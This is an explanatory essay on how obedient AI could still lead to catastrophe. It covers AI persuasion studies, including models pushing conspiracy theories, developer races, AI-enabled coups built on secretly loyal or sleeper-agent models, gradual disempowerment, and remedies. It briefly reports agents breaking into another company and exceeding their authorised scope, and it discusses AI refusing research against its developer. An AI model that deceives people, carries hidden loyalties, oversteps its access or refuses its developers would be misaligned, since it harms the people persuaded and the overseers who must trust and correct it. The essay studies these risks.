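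In the donation experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Typing to strangers may not be the canvassers' strongest skill, and people part with pennies much more easily than with savings. Still, the experiment shows that AI can affect what people do as well as the opinions they report.

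Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

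Changing someone's view of a policy is also much easier than changing their values. A person may come to support a new tax because they heard a new argument about its effects, while still caring about the same things. These experiments provide little evidence about how easily an AI could make someone stop caring about poor people.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories and into them

The same abilities can make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied to their evidence point by point. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true.

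In 2026 the same three researchers repeated the test with 2,193 new participants. In the experiment with a control group, belief fell 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who discussed something unrelated. The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The conversations still reduced belief when the AI wrote much less, or when participants knew it would try to change their minds. The effect was much smaller when the AI had to avoid facts and reasoned arguments.

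Other trials have extended the result. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that short AI conversations reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories (*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in 2025. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points in both cases, even though almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about the Trump shooting, the AI relied less on evidence than it does with older conspiracy theories, and more often urged caution while so little was known. The evidence that people also became more sceptical of later conspiracy theories was mixed.

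AI can also strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories. The experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues involved 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, a model without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be chance. An ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects. People also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's and said it gave them more new information.

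Some results were more encouraging. Very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a theory than when it argued for one. After the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and the AI corrected its false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but not noticeably worse at arguing against them. The researchers also tested four newer models, explicitly allowing them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory anyway, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed their instructions.

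### Whether persuasive AI is accurate

The 2025 experiments on political persuasion suggest that making AI more persuasive tends to make it less accurate. Across 466,769 claims, 81% were accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, which made it more persuasive, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that chatbots were especially likely to be inaccurate when supporting right-wing positions. They warn, as Nature Asia (2025) reports, that this imbalance can occur even when the AI is told to be truthful.

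The false claims may be a side effect of making so many claims. When the 2025 researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their suspicion that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false (a correlation of 0.05).

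This seems to conflict with the finding that instructing AI to be truthful made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A likely explanation is that people can say plenty of true things on either side of most policy questions, but far fewer in favour of a false conspiracy theory. If so, requiring AI to be truthful will protect people best when the evidence clearly favours one side, and will do little on questions of value, where someone can argue for almost any position without saying anything false.

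### From persuasion to existential catastrophe

Changing a few opinions about British policy is not an existential risk, but it could become one if it led to a disaster that people could no longer correct.

An attacker may not need to persuade many people. Suppose nine board members must decide by majority vote whether to release an AI that might be dangerous, and each independently has a 40% chance of voting yes. The board approves the release about 27% of the time. If a persuasive AI raises each member's chance to 50%, the board approves it half the time. A head of government might also consult the same AI every day for years, which gives the AI far more opportunities to influence them than a nine-minute chat. Targeting a few powerful people requires the least persuasion, but the experiments above didn't test people with this much responsibility, and such people usually have other advisers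 who might notice that something is wrong.

Locking in an ideology would take more persuasion over a much longer time. A government could train the only permitted chatbot to defend its doctrine and use AI to filter out criticism. Each conversation's effect might fade within months, but people would have another conversation the next day, and their children would grow up without hearing anything else. Something similar could happen with less coercion if most people relied on a few companies' AIs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that those companies could decide which positions their models will argue for, so their influence could grow even if everyone had equal access to the models. For this to be an existential catastrophe, the ideology would have to cover nearly the whole world and permanently prevent a good future. It is also not yet known whether daily conversations add up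 to lasting belief.

A society could also lose the shared knowledge it needs to correct its mistakes. Suppose doctors warn that a new virus could kill most of humanity. If the AIs used by half the population call the warning a hoax, people who can't tell which claims are false may ignore the warning or trust nobody. Corrections worked very well in the conspiracy experiments, but the researchers admitted misleading people, and their AI corrected its own false claims. A real manipulator is unlikely to admit anything, and the victims' own AIs might tell them that the correction is false.

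### Reasons to expect less

Participants in these experiments volunteered for a paid survey. Outside an experiment, many people would close the chat or never open it. Both teams led by Hackenburg regard limited attention as a serious obstacle, and the more recent paper notes that how many people see a message usually varies much more than how persuasive it is. A weaker argument may therefore change more minds than a stronger one if it reaches many more people.

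Effects on voting also seem to be smaller than effects on policy opinions. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which an AI argued for one of the top two candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that an AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. This is a larger shift than a typical video advertisement achieves, but it is a shift in stated preference after a conversation in which participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

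In a real campaign, the other side would have AI too. If two equally persuasive AIs push voters in opposite directions, much of their influence may cancel out, and people may be more likely to pass on true claims than false ones. In one experiment on conspiracy theories, participants wrote social media posts before and after a conversation with an AI. When the AI had argued against a theory, the share willing to post in favour of it fell by 24 points and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When the AI was instructed to argue for the theory, the share willing to post in favour rose by less than 9 points with three of the four models. With GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow those instructions, it fell by 21 points. Nobody published these posts, but what people say they would share has been a reasonable guide to what they actually share.

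Competition protects people less if only one side can reach them, or if one side has much more money, as in the valley. Knowing that a message comes from an AI may not help much either, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Defensive AI is probably the best answer to false claims. It could check messages as they arrive and supply what they leave out. This might not take a long conversation, since in *Just the Facts* a single tailored message had roughly 80% of the effect of a full dialogue. A resident of the valley could use such an AI to check the company's figures. But if he asks it whether he should still love the valley, its answer will also influence him, and he will have to decide whether to trust his own AI more than the company's.

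## Bad collective decisions made with obedient AI

The mining company set out to mislead the people in the valley, but a group can also reach disaster when nobody misleads anyone, every AI does what its principal intends, and every leader wants things to go well. Each leader makes a choice that is sensible given what the others are doing, and together these choices produce an outcome they would all reject.

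### A race between two developers

Two developers, or two governments, are building very powerful AI. If both are cautious, they split the benefits and get 50 points each. If one races while the other is cautious, the racer gets 70 and the other gets 30. Each racer skips checks on what it asks its AI to make, such as a new weapon or an engineered microbe, which adds 20 percentage points to the chance that everybody loses everything.

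If only one side races, it can expect 80% of 70 points, or 56, while its cautious rival can expect 80% of 30, or 24. If both race, the chance of losing everything is 40%, so each can expect 60% of 50, or 30.

| Expected points | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Be cautious** | 50 | 24 |
| **Race** | 56 | 30 |

Each developer gets 6 points more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 30 when they could have had 50. Better intent alignment wouldn't help them, because their AIs already obey.

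This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and the result depends on the numbers. With the same 70–30 split, racing stops being worthwhile once each racer adds more than about 29 points of risk. At 30 points, a lone racer would expect 49, and a developer whose rival was racing would expect 20 from racing too and 21 from staying cautious. If both developers knew this, they would be cautious. But if the true figure were 30 and they believed it was 20, they would race and expect 20 each, so a mistake about the danger can do as much damage as competition.

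The example also assumes that neither developer cares what the other gets. If each valued the other's gains even a quarter as much as its own, caution would be the better choice in both columns. Two companies in the same country might care that much about each other's customers, but hostile governments might not. The table leaves out people who belong to neither side, although the disaster would harm them too.

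Real developers also choose more than once, so they can watch each other and slow down when a rival does. This often makes cooperation possible, but it helps less if the race is short or if a developer can win it with one secret sprint.

An enforceable agreement changes the result if the penalty for racing is greater than the 6 points a cheat gains. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty has to be more than 12. A promise with no penalty leaves the payoffs in the table unchanged. The penalty must also be enforceable against the winner, which may not be possible if the winner is a country whose AI has just given it an overwhelming military lead.

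One reader of Dai's 2025 list doubted that persuading the leaders of AI companies would achieve much, because a leader worried enough to slow down would face pressure from investors and might lose the job or fall behind competitors. The reader added that many leaders, investors and early employees had started out very concerned about safety, and the companies were racing anyway. The reader wanted to spread power over AI more widely. Dai replied that a larger number of developers would still have to compete with one another, and that if investors and markets are the obstacle, leaders with more concentrated power should be easier to persuade.

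The arithmetic in the example supports Dai on this point, since a third racer would raise the chance of losing everything to 60%. But the surest way to end a race is to leave only one developer, with nobody to keep that developer in check.

### Judgement that lags behind technology

Groups can also fail because a technology arrives before they know what to do with it. Dai imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which somebody creates an aligned AI that is very good at designing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody had such weapons. But if several countries can use the AI, they may soon have the weapons, while their diplomats work only slightly faster than before.

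*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that produces a century of technological progress in a few years. If that progress took five years, a hard decision that used to come up once a decade would come up every six months, and a government elected for four years would face 80 years of change. The decisions would include what to do about new weapons of mass destruction, who may claim resources in space, and how to treat digital beings that might matter morally. Many would be hard to reverse.

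Dai doubts that AI will improve people's judgement at the same rate, because training an AI usually requires either a huge number of examples or feedback that is quick and easy to get, such as whether a program runs or a proof has a gap. Nobody can check this way whether a fifty-year plan is wise, or whether the player may switch off the game with the creatures in it. Besides philosophy, Dai worries about high-level strategy, such as deciding whether to be in a race at all. He expects companies to train AI for more concrete planning, which earns them money.

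In 2018 he compared this problem to the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists use to sort problems by difficulty. A sudoku may be hard to solve, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid. Problems like this are near the bottom of the hierarchy. Questions like "Does White have a move that wins whatever Black replies?" are one level up. Even if someone points out the right move, we still have to consider every reply to check it. Each further level adds one more move, by White and Black in turn.

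Dai suspected that several approaches to alignment would produce AI that is mainly good at problems low in the hierarchy, while progress in philosophy might be high in the hierarchy or outside it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he explains that a proof can settle a debate in mathematics, perhaps after a few more rounds of finding and fixing flaws. Philosophers keep producing arguments, counterarguments and replies, and possibly no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle a debate. He also compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its answer any number of times and may eventually settle on the right one, but never signals that it has finished.

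The number of arguments grows quickly too. If every argument has three plausible replies, there are 59,049 lines of debate after ten rounds. An AI could write them all, but a government with a month to decide could not read them. Even philosophers who have read the same arguments often disagree. Dai expects many people would be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusion.

He doubts that present methods would teach an AI to do this well. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, judging them, and gradually changing how one does both. Machine learning might be able to copy people's judgements of existing arguments, but it has far fewer examples of people inventing good new ones, and nobody can record the slow change in how a philosopher thinks.

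The comparison with the hierarchy is only an analogy, since the hierarchy applies to precisely defined problems and nobody has defined philosophy that precisely. One forum reader also thought Dai had misunderstood what philosophy is for, arguing that philosophers are terrible at finding answers but very good at finding questions and separating out manageable pieces for the sciences to work on. If this is right, faster science would eventually help with some of the questions that worry Dai. But a government deciding whether to ban a weapon can't wait until the relevant science exists.

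Dai later noticed a reason to expect the opposite. Philosophers and strategists mostly don't have to wait for experiments as scientists do, so faster thinking would speed up their work more. If a drug needs five years of thought and five years of trials, an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people would cut the total from ten years to just over five. It would do ten years of philosophical thinking in about five weeks. Dai wasn't sure what to conclude from this.

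The calculation assumes that the AI thinks as well as people do, only faster. If it is better at making arguments convincing than at making them correct, Dai fears it could slow philosophy down. People would waste time on clever but wrong arguments, or become more confident in mistakes they had already made.

Recent evidence gives his original worry some support. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score on the original version was about 5% in July 2025. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from unpublished research papers, where success is much harder to define. The agents did all the engineering, but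 the papers' authors rejected both results.

Two failures are a small sample, and results from AI research may not apply to philosophy. The jump in mathematics also shows how quickly a weakness can disappear. Still, the agents succeeded at the part with quick feedback and failed at the part where experienced people had to judge the quality of the work.

### Seizing power with loyal AI

A ruler today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check on power, even in established democracies. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects would be best placed to misuse it.

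A head of state could do some of this openly, by replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeys only him. A general strike would then achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. He would not need his supporters either once AI could replace them too.

The leader of an AI company would have to be more secretive. He might replace his researchers with AI that obeys him, then order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would help build the following generation and pass the loyalty on, until the army bought drones running models that had it. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it. This supports one step of the scenario, but it doesn't show that a loyalty would survive several generations of models or get past the army's own tests.

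Such a leader could also keep the most capable AI for himself. If it could do research better than people, his project might get far ahead of all others and of the agencies responsible for inspecting it. He wouldn't need to control the whole army to seize power. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept the other forces from intervening.

In the report's fictional example, Nathan Reeves runs a government AI project and worries that Pentagon officials will turn his work into a weapon. His AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Later, when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. He may have believed throughout that he was preventing something worse.

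The robots are aligned with Reeves but not with the army that bought them. Better techniques for making AI follow its principal's intentions would therefore help whichever of the two became the principal.

Some readers replied that a coup by people might prevent something worse. Davidson and colleagues had said that human takeover would deserve attention even if it were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it. One reader used this figure to argue that if AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and human takeover only a tenth of it, a coup that ended the race would be the better outcome whenever the chance of AI takeover was above 10%. At 20%, for instance, the coup would destroy 10% of the future's value but avoid an expected loss of 20%.

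This assumes that a coup is as likely to replace an AI takeover as an ordinary future in which nobody takes over. Another participant in the discussion thought this unlikely. If AI seizes a country for somebody and then hands over power as ordered, it was probably obedient enough that an AI takeover was never very likely. If the chance of an AI takeover in such cases was really 4%, the coup would do more than twice as much harm as it prevented.

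Plotting a coup might also make an AI takeover easier. Most people would oppose the plot, so the plotter couldn't rely on them to check what the AI was doing. Misaligned AI could leave the new ruler in place for a while because other governments would prefer to deal with a human. The race between countries might also continue. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that one person taking over the world could be even worse than AI doing so. If so, the first step of the reader's calculation is wrong.

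Fear of coups can be dangerous too. A leader who worries that his opponents will use AI to seize power may install his own allies at the AI companies, or try to seize power first. One reader compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union supported dictators whose loyalty was very doubtful.

The race and the coup require opposite precautions. Having fewer developers makes it easier for them to agree to be cautious, but it also makes it easier for one of them to gain the exclusive access that a coup requires. People disagree about which danger is greater, and no general rule about how widely to spread power over AI addresses both.

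### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose their power even if nobody tried to take it. Hadshar has since argued that more gradual changes, such as growing inequality and AI weakening people's ability to understand the world, might be just as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how this might happen. Governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. An economy needs workers, and an army needs healthy soldiers. Even the cruellest governments of the past depended on people, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. This dependence has always protected people, so it is easy to overlook.

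For more than a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. People earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want, which gives businesses a reason to supply those things. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would shrink, and so would most people's influence over what businesses produce.

Employers could bring this about without bad intentions. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than one that let AI decide. Training a surgeon can take twenty years, while a company can copy an AI in minutes. Employers also have to obey minimum-wage laws and pay social contributions for people, but not for AI. Expectations could also speed up the change. If students believe that AI will soon read medical scans, fewer will train to read them, and hospitals will need the AI sooner.

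The government's interests would change too. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because educated and healthy people earn more. If its money came from a few AI companies, schools would only be an expense. Oil states are a partial comparison. Some treat their citizens badly, but Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has saved much of the money for its people. Good institutions can therefore survive a change in the source of government revenue, though Norway has always needed workers.

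Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. For example, voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that had grown rich by using AI could fund lobbying and media that opposed the law. If the law failed, the companies would get even richer.

People might live comfortably on benefits or investments while more and more of the economy served purposes that had nothing to do with them. AI companies might instead outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the milder outcome as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards the future it wanted.

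The main reply, from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that if AI is aligned and earns no wages of its own, all the income it generates goes to its owners, who are people. Even if AI did earn wages, competition from new copies might push them down to the cost of running a computer, and governments could tax whatever was left. A few people would probably become extremely rich and powerful, but humanity as a whole would not lose control.

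The same post questions how the most powerful people would lose out. A few dozen people lead the governments and companies that matter most in AI. Aligned AI could give them truthful advisers to warn them if they were about to lose everything, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. The post puts the chance that all of humanity is disempowered despite good alignment at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or of catastrophe from misalignment. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

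Part of the disagreement is about who the AI is aligned with. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that companies, governments and other organisations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. If the AI is aligned with these organisations, it will serve people only to the extent that the organisations do, and he thinks they do so much less than it seems. An AI might faithfully increase a company's market share for decades without any shareholder getting the future they wanted.

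*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to construct a more convincing version of the argument, in which people who let slightly misaligned AI do as it likes outcompete more careful people. If each group starts with half of all wealth, and the careless group's wealth grows by 10% a year while the careful group's grows by 8%, the careful group will own about 29% after fifty years and 14% after a hundred. The careless might also come to believe that the AI's projects are worthwhile, because that belief would excuse what they were doing. However, this version requires somewhat misaligned AI, so it isn't purely a case of obedient AI.

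The reply is fairly strong against the version with obedient AI, but it offers little comfort to people who own nothing. They would depend on the goodwill of a small elite that no longer needed them. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how the elite behaved and whether anyone could ever replace it. The earlier doubts about people with unchecked power apply here too.

The post also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have better AI to help. That works only if they still have some influence when they notice the problem. People whose work nobody needs can't put pressure on anyone by striking, and an insecure government might not let citizens have AI that could organise an effective protest. It may therefore be best to protect people's influence before its loss becomes obvious.

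### The record of 2026

In 2026 the leading AI developers faced choices similar to those in the race example. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it changed the policy so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

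The example predicts this change. Being cautious while a rival races gives the worst result in the table, and a developer with a long lead gives up less by being cautious. The new policy is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, even at a company whose founders were unusually worried about AI.

OpenAI's conduct fits the example less well. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused training again in September after further incidents. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reports that the company dropped the planned October release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI did this without any agreement that its rivals would stop too, whereas the developers in the table would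 never stop without one.

The table leaves out costs that fall on the racer alone, such as lawsuits and lost customers. These costs may explain why OpenAI stopped, since its agents had already attacked another company. They would do much less to restrain a racer if the danger showed no warning signs before it became irreversible.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry didn't need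 to slow down.

Anthropic had committed to only the first of the three proposals, and ten days after the essay it released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. Amodei may still have been sincere, since a developer in the example can prefer mutual caution and yet race until its rivals agree to stop. But leading companies may also gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up, so their support for a slowdown doesn't prove that they think it's necessary.

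We can't infer from any of this how likely a race is to end in catastrophe. Companies can abandon a promise under pressure whether the danger is large or small, and the 20 points in the example are invented. The year's incidents are better evidence of danger, but they involved agents that went beyond what anyone had asked of them, so they are more informative about misalignment and weak security than about what groups would do with obedient AI.

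Governments could have rewarded caution, but so far they have mostly relied on voluntary measures. Donald Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Auditors might make it easier to see who is racing, but nobody faces a penalty for racing.

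The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Talks are a necessary first step toward limiting a race, but neither government has yet accepted a limit. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

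Binding rules are arriving more slowly. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review (2026), reports that the European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. New York's law on the most advanced models takes effect in January 2027. So a developer deciding this autumn whether to race would have almost the same incentives as before the calls to slow down.

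## Proposed remedies

Rules that slow a race would not help if the winner became a ruler whose values then failed. In 2018 Dai suggested addressing that problem with an AI that serves better versions of people than the ones who run it. Most later proposals are less ambitious, and few address more than one or two of the four kinds of human safety problem.

### Serving idealised humans

Under Dai's hybrid design, the AI's final goal is to do what a group of idealised humans would want after reflecting until their views settled. These humans could be detailed computer copies of human brains, living together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment. Nobody could manipulate them there, and they wouldn't have to face anything strange before they were ready. The design aims to protect the AI's goal from value corruption caused by power, unfamiliar situations or somebody else's AI.

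Running these copies for long enough would take far too much computing power. Dai, crediting a hint from a forum reader, proposes telling the AI that real people are a useful guide to what the idealised ones would say. The AI learns from real people only to predict those answers, until it has better evidence.

Suppose the leaders who built the virtual world had owned such an AI. At first it would have followed their wishes about hospitals and roads, because the idealised humans would probably have agreed with them. Once the leaders were spending their days in the virtual world and wanted to move everyone else in, the AI could have attributed this wish to the virtual world's influence on them and given it little weight. An AI whose final goal was to satisfy the leaders would just have updated its estimate of what they wanted.

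One reader suggested building this with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations, in this case the simulation of the idealised humans. The algorithm would receive the simulation's early stages along with what real people say, and learn how well people's statements predict the rest of the simulation. This is only a sketch, and known logical inductors are far too slow for practical use.

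Shah had thought the AI was meant to ignore real people once they contradicted one another in unfamiliar situations. Dai thought this would be too late because everyone might be corrupted in the same direction, like the people in the virtual world, who all agree on how good it is. He wanted the AI to start estimating the idealised humans' views as soon as it could, and to resist any attempt by real people to change its final goal.

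That resistance is also the design's greatest danger. Designers have to decide whose brains to copy and what counts as a safe environment, and they may get only one chance. Until the AI can predict the idealised humans well, it also depends on real people, who could do irreversible harm. Another reader noted that rough copies might be less reliable than real people, perhaps staying sane for only an hour at a time, and that only their surroundings make them safer. Rough copies might design better ones, but this works only if each round removes more errors than it adds.

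In many cases, Shah would trust people who were in a situation over idealised people reasoning about it from somewhere safe. He pointed to Hitchens, who changed his mind about waterboarding only after undergoing it, and to worries about charities that decide from afar what poor people need. People who had lived only in a sheltered world would also face a distributional shift when they encountered the real one.

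Christiano replied that idealised humans could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. Dai added that they could try waterboarding once they had found a safe way, whereas real people have to face new things whether they are ready or not. Shah accepted this and took back his claim about trusting real people more. He had thought the aim was to shield the idealised humans from corrupting experiences, but it was to let them have those experiences at their own pace.

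His concession leaves some problems unsolved. Idealised humans might refuse to be waterboarded because it would hurt them, even if the AI needed to know what they would learn from it. Dai had pointed out that the idealised humans might favour themselves over the real people they represent. Slepnev thought they might conclude that they were in a simulation, which could change how they behave.

Shah was also pessimistic because thousands of years of thought have produced so little agreement about what is good. Dai answered that this is a tiny fraction of the computation the universe could do, and that a partial remedy can still help. In his view, the ideal approach would be to work out what doing philosophy consists of and teach that to an AI, which could then find out for itself what is good. He thought this might be feasible, partly because so few people had tried. He was still pessimistic,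 because he expected somebody to build unsafe AI first.

### Trainers and users

Shah's plan is to train the people who supervise AI. Each AI would learn its supervisor's habits of thought, so it would consider whether people were ready for a new technology before giving it to them.

Christiano distinguishes between the people who teach an AI, something like Google engineers, and the people who use it, like visitors to Google's website. The engineer trains a system to answer what an AI should do to help a particular customer, and the finished AI acts on the answers. Google can select its engineers, train them and arrange their work so that one person's mistake does little damage, but it can't do the same with its customers, which limits what these safeguards can achieve.

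Dai noticed that the company limits how its AI helps customers. Google's AI wouldn't tell a customer how to break into a bank or let her modify the AI, so he thought "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" described it better than "corrigible". These limits can protect the customer from her own bad judgement, but they also make the company's motives matter. Christiano expected the AI to inherit some of the imperfections in its engineers' motives.

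For users, Christiano suggested other measures. Researchers could study which pressures corrupt people's values, and developers could make AI better at helping people work out what they really want. Designers could choose safer default settings for products that might manipulate people. For example, a companion app could end a conversation after an hour unless the user had chosen otherwise, since many users would never change the setting. Society could also give unusually wise people more influence. In the long run he expects AI to do most of this work, so human efforts matter mainly because a lot of damage could happen before then.

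Another drawback of Shah's plan is that it would probably require preventing people from running an AI without a trained supervisor. Dai asked whether the supervisors would then be a cabal with power over everyone else's technology, and whether any training could reliably keep that power from corrupting them. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but wasn't sure it was fatal. Selecting supervisors carefully might help more than training them, because the evidence that dominant people seek power and cheat is stronger than the evidence that power makes people worse.

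### AI that improves judgement

Nobody can replace the people who use AI, but AI might help them think more wisely. Chi Nguyen, who has studied how AI should reason about difficult philosophical questions, would probably put this ahead of every other intervention if humans keep control of AI. This help addresses both judgement that lags behind technology and values that fail in unfamiliar situations. Nguyen uses "wisdom" to mean careful moral reflection more than accurate forecasting.

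Developers could prepare AI broadly for high-stakes philosophical questions, improve its reasoning on a few important topics, or steer it towards particular views. Broad preparation would achieve the most if it worked. Steering is probably the easiest, but Nguyen regards it as a possible last resort.

Developers would prepare an AI broadly by exposing it to strange and important questions during training, so that it doesn't first encounter them in use. They could then find out what it would tell the owner of a game full of sentient creatures before such an owner existed. They could also train it to notice when a question has so little evidence that the answer depends on intuition, and to hand such questions back to people, perhaps particular ones. Nguyen warns that exposing AI to strange questions might make it harder to control. Handing questions back helps only if the people who receive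 them have better intuitions than the AI.

Developers may influence people's judgement without meaning to. Nguyen compares a politically "woke" AI with one that emphasises loyalty and rules and one that recommends extreme honesty in every situation. If most people consulted the same AI, humanity's future might depend on the assumptions of the contractors who rated its answers.

Better information can also do harm by preventing agreements that would protect both sides. In a version of Nguyen's example, two farmers each have a 10% chance of losing their harvest, and they agree to share any loss, which makes both safer. But if one of them can ask an AI before agreeing whether her harvest will fail, she will want the deal only when the answer is yes. The other farmer, knowing this, will refuse, and neither will have any protection. Similarly, rival governments may agree to share the benefits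 of AI while neither knows who will win the race, but a government whose AI predicts victory has less reason to sign.

Simpler tools would leave more of the thinking to people. AI could make war games cheaper by playing the other governments, which would let officials test more strategies. It could also help groups vote through "liquid democracy", in which people either vote themselves or lend their vote to somebody they trust. Google tried this in 2015 to choose office snacks, and AI delegates could make it practical for larger questions, although a delegate that faithfully copies its owner's preferences will also copy the owner's mistakes. One reader recommended tools for human groups to Dai because they might be less open to harmful use than AI that is itself a brilliant strategist, though they would still help a group plotting a coup.

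### Advice to stop

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Dai (2026) considers how AI that excels at strategy might be useful. He had hoped that AI with good philosophical judgement would guide people through the transition to much more powerful AI, but he now thinks this may be too hard to build. Like philosophy, strategy offers little feedback to train on, but people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and developers could build up to it from simpler kinds of planning they already know how to train.

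Dai imagines an aligned AI of roughly human ability that is about to take part in recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. The AI realises that it isn't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to do this safely, so it explains the danger to people and helps them organise a global pause. This would help with races and with slow judgement, because the AI would warn people before they made an irreversible choice.

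Other writers have proposed that AI should refuse to do such research. Dai thinks this is less promising, because an AI that refuses is misaligned with its developer, who can probably train the refusal away. Like many human researchers, the AI may also fail to see why it should refuse.

His own plan assumes that the AI is already aligned, and he acknowledges that better strategy could help a misaligned AI take over. One reader of the post doubted that a lack of insight is the problem, arguing that plenty of people already realise that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't coordinate the world. The same reader feared that developers would train AI to underestimate the risks of more capable AI, so that it would stop protesting and keep working.

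Somebody else thought that AI wouldn't need much strategic ability to advise people to slow down unless they want to take a big risk. It could reach that conclusion just by observing that the most relevant experts disagree dramatically about whether alignment is on track. If so, a better strategist would add little, and the difficulty is getting people to act on the advice.

### Recognising good advice and following it

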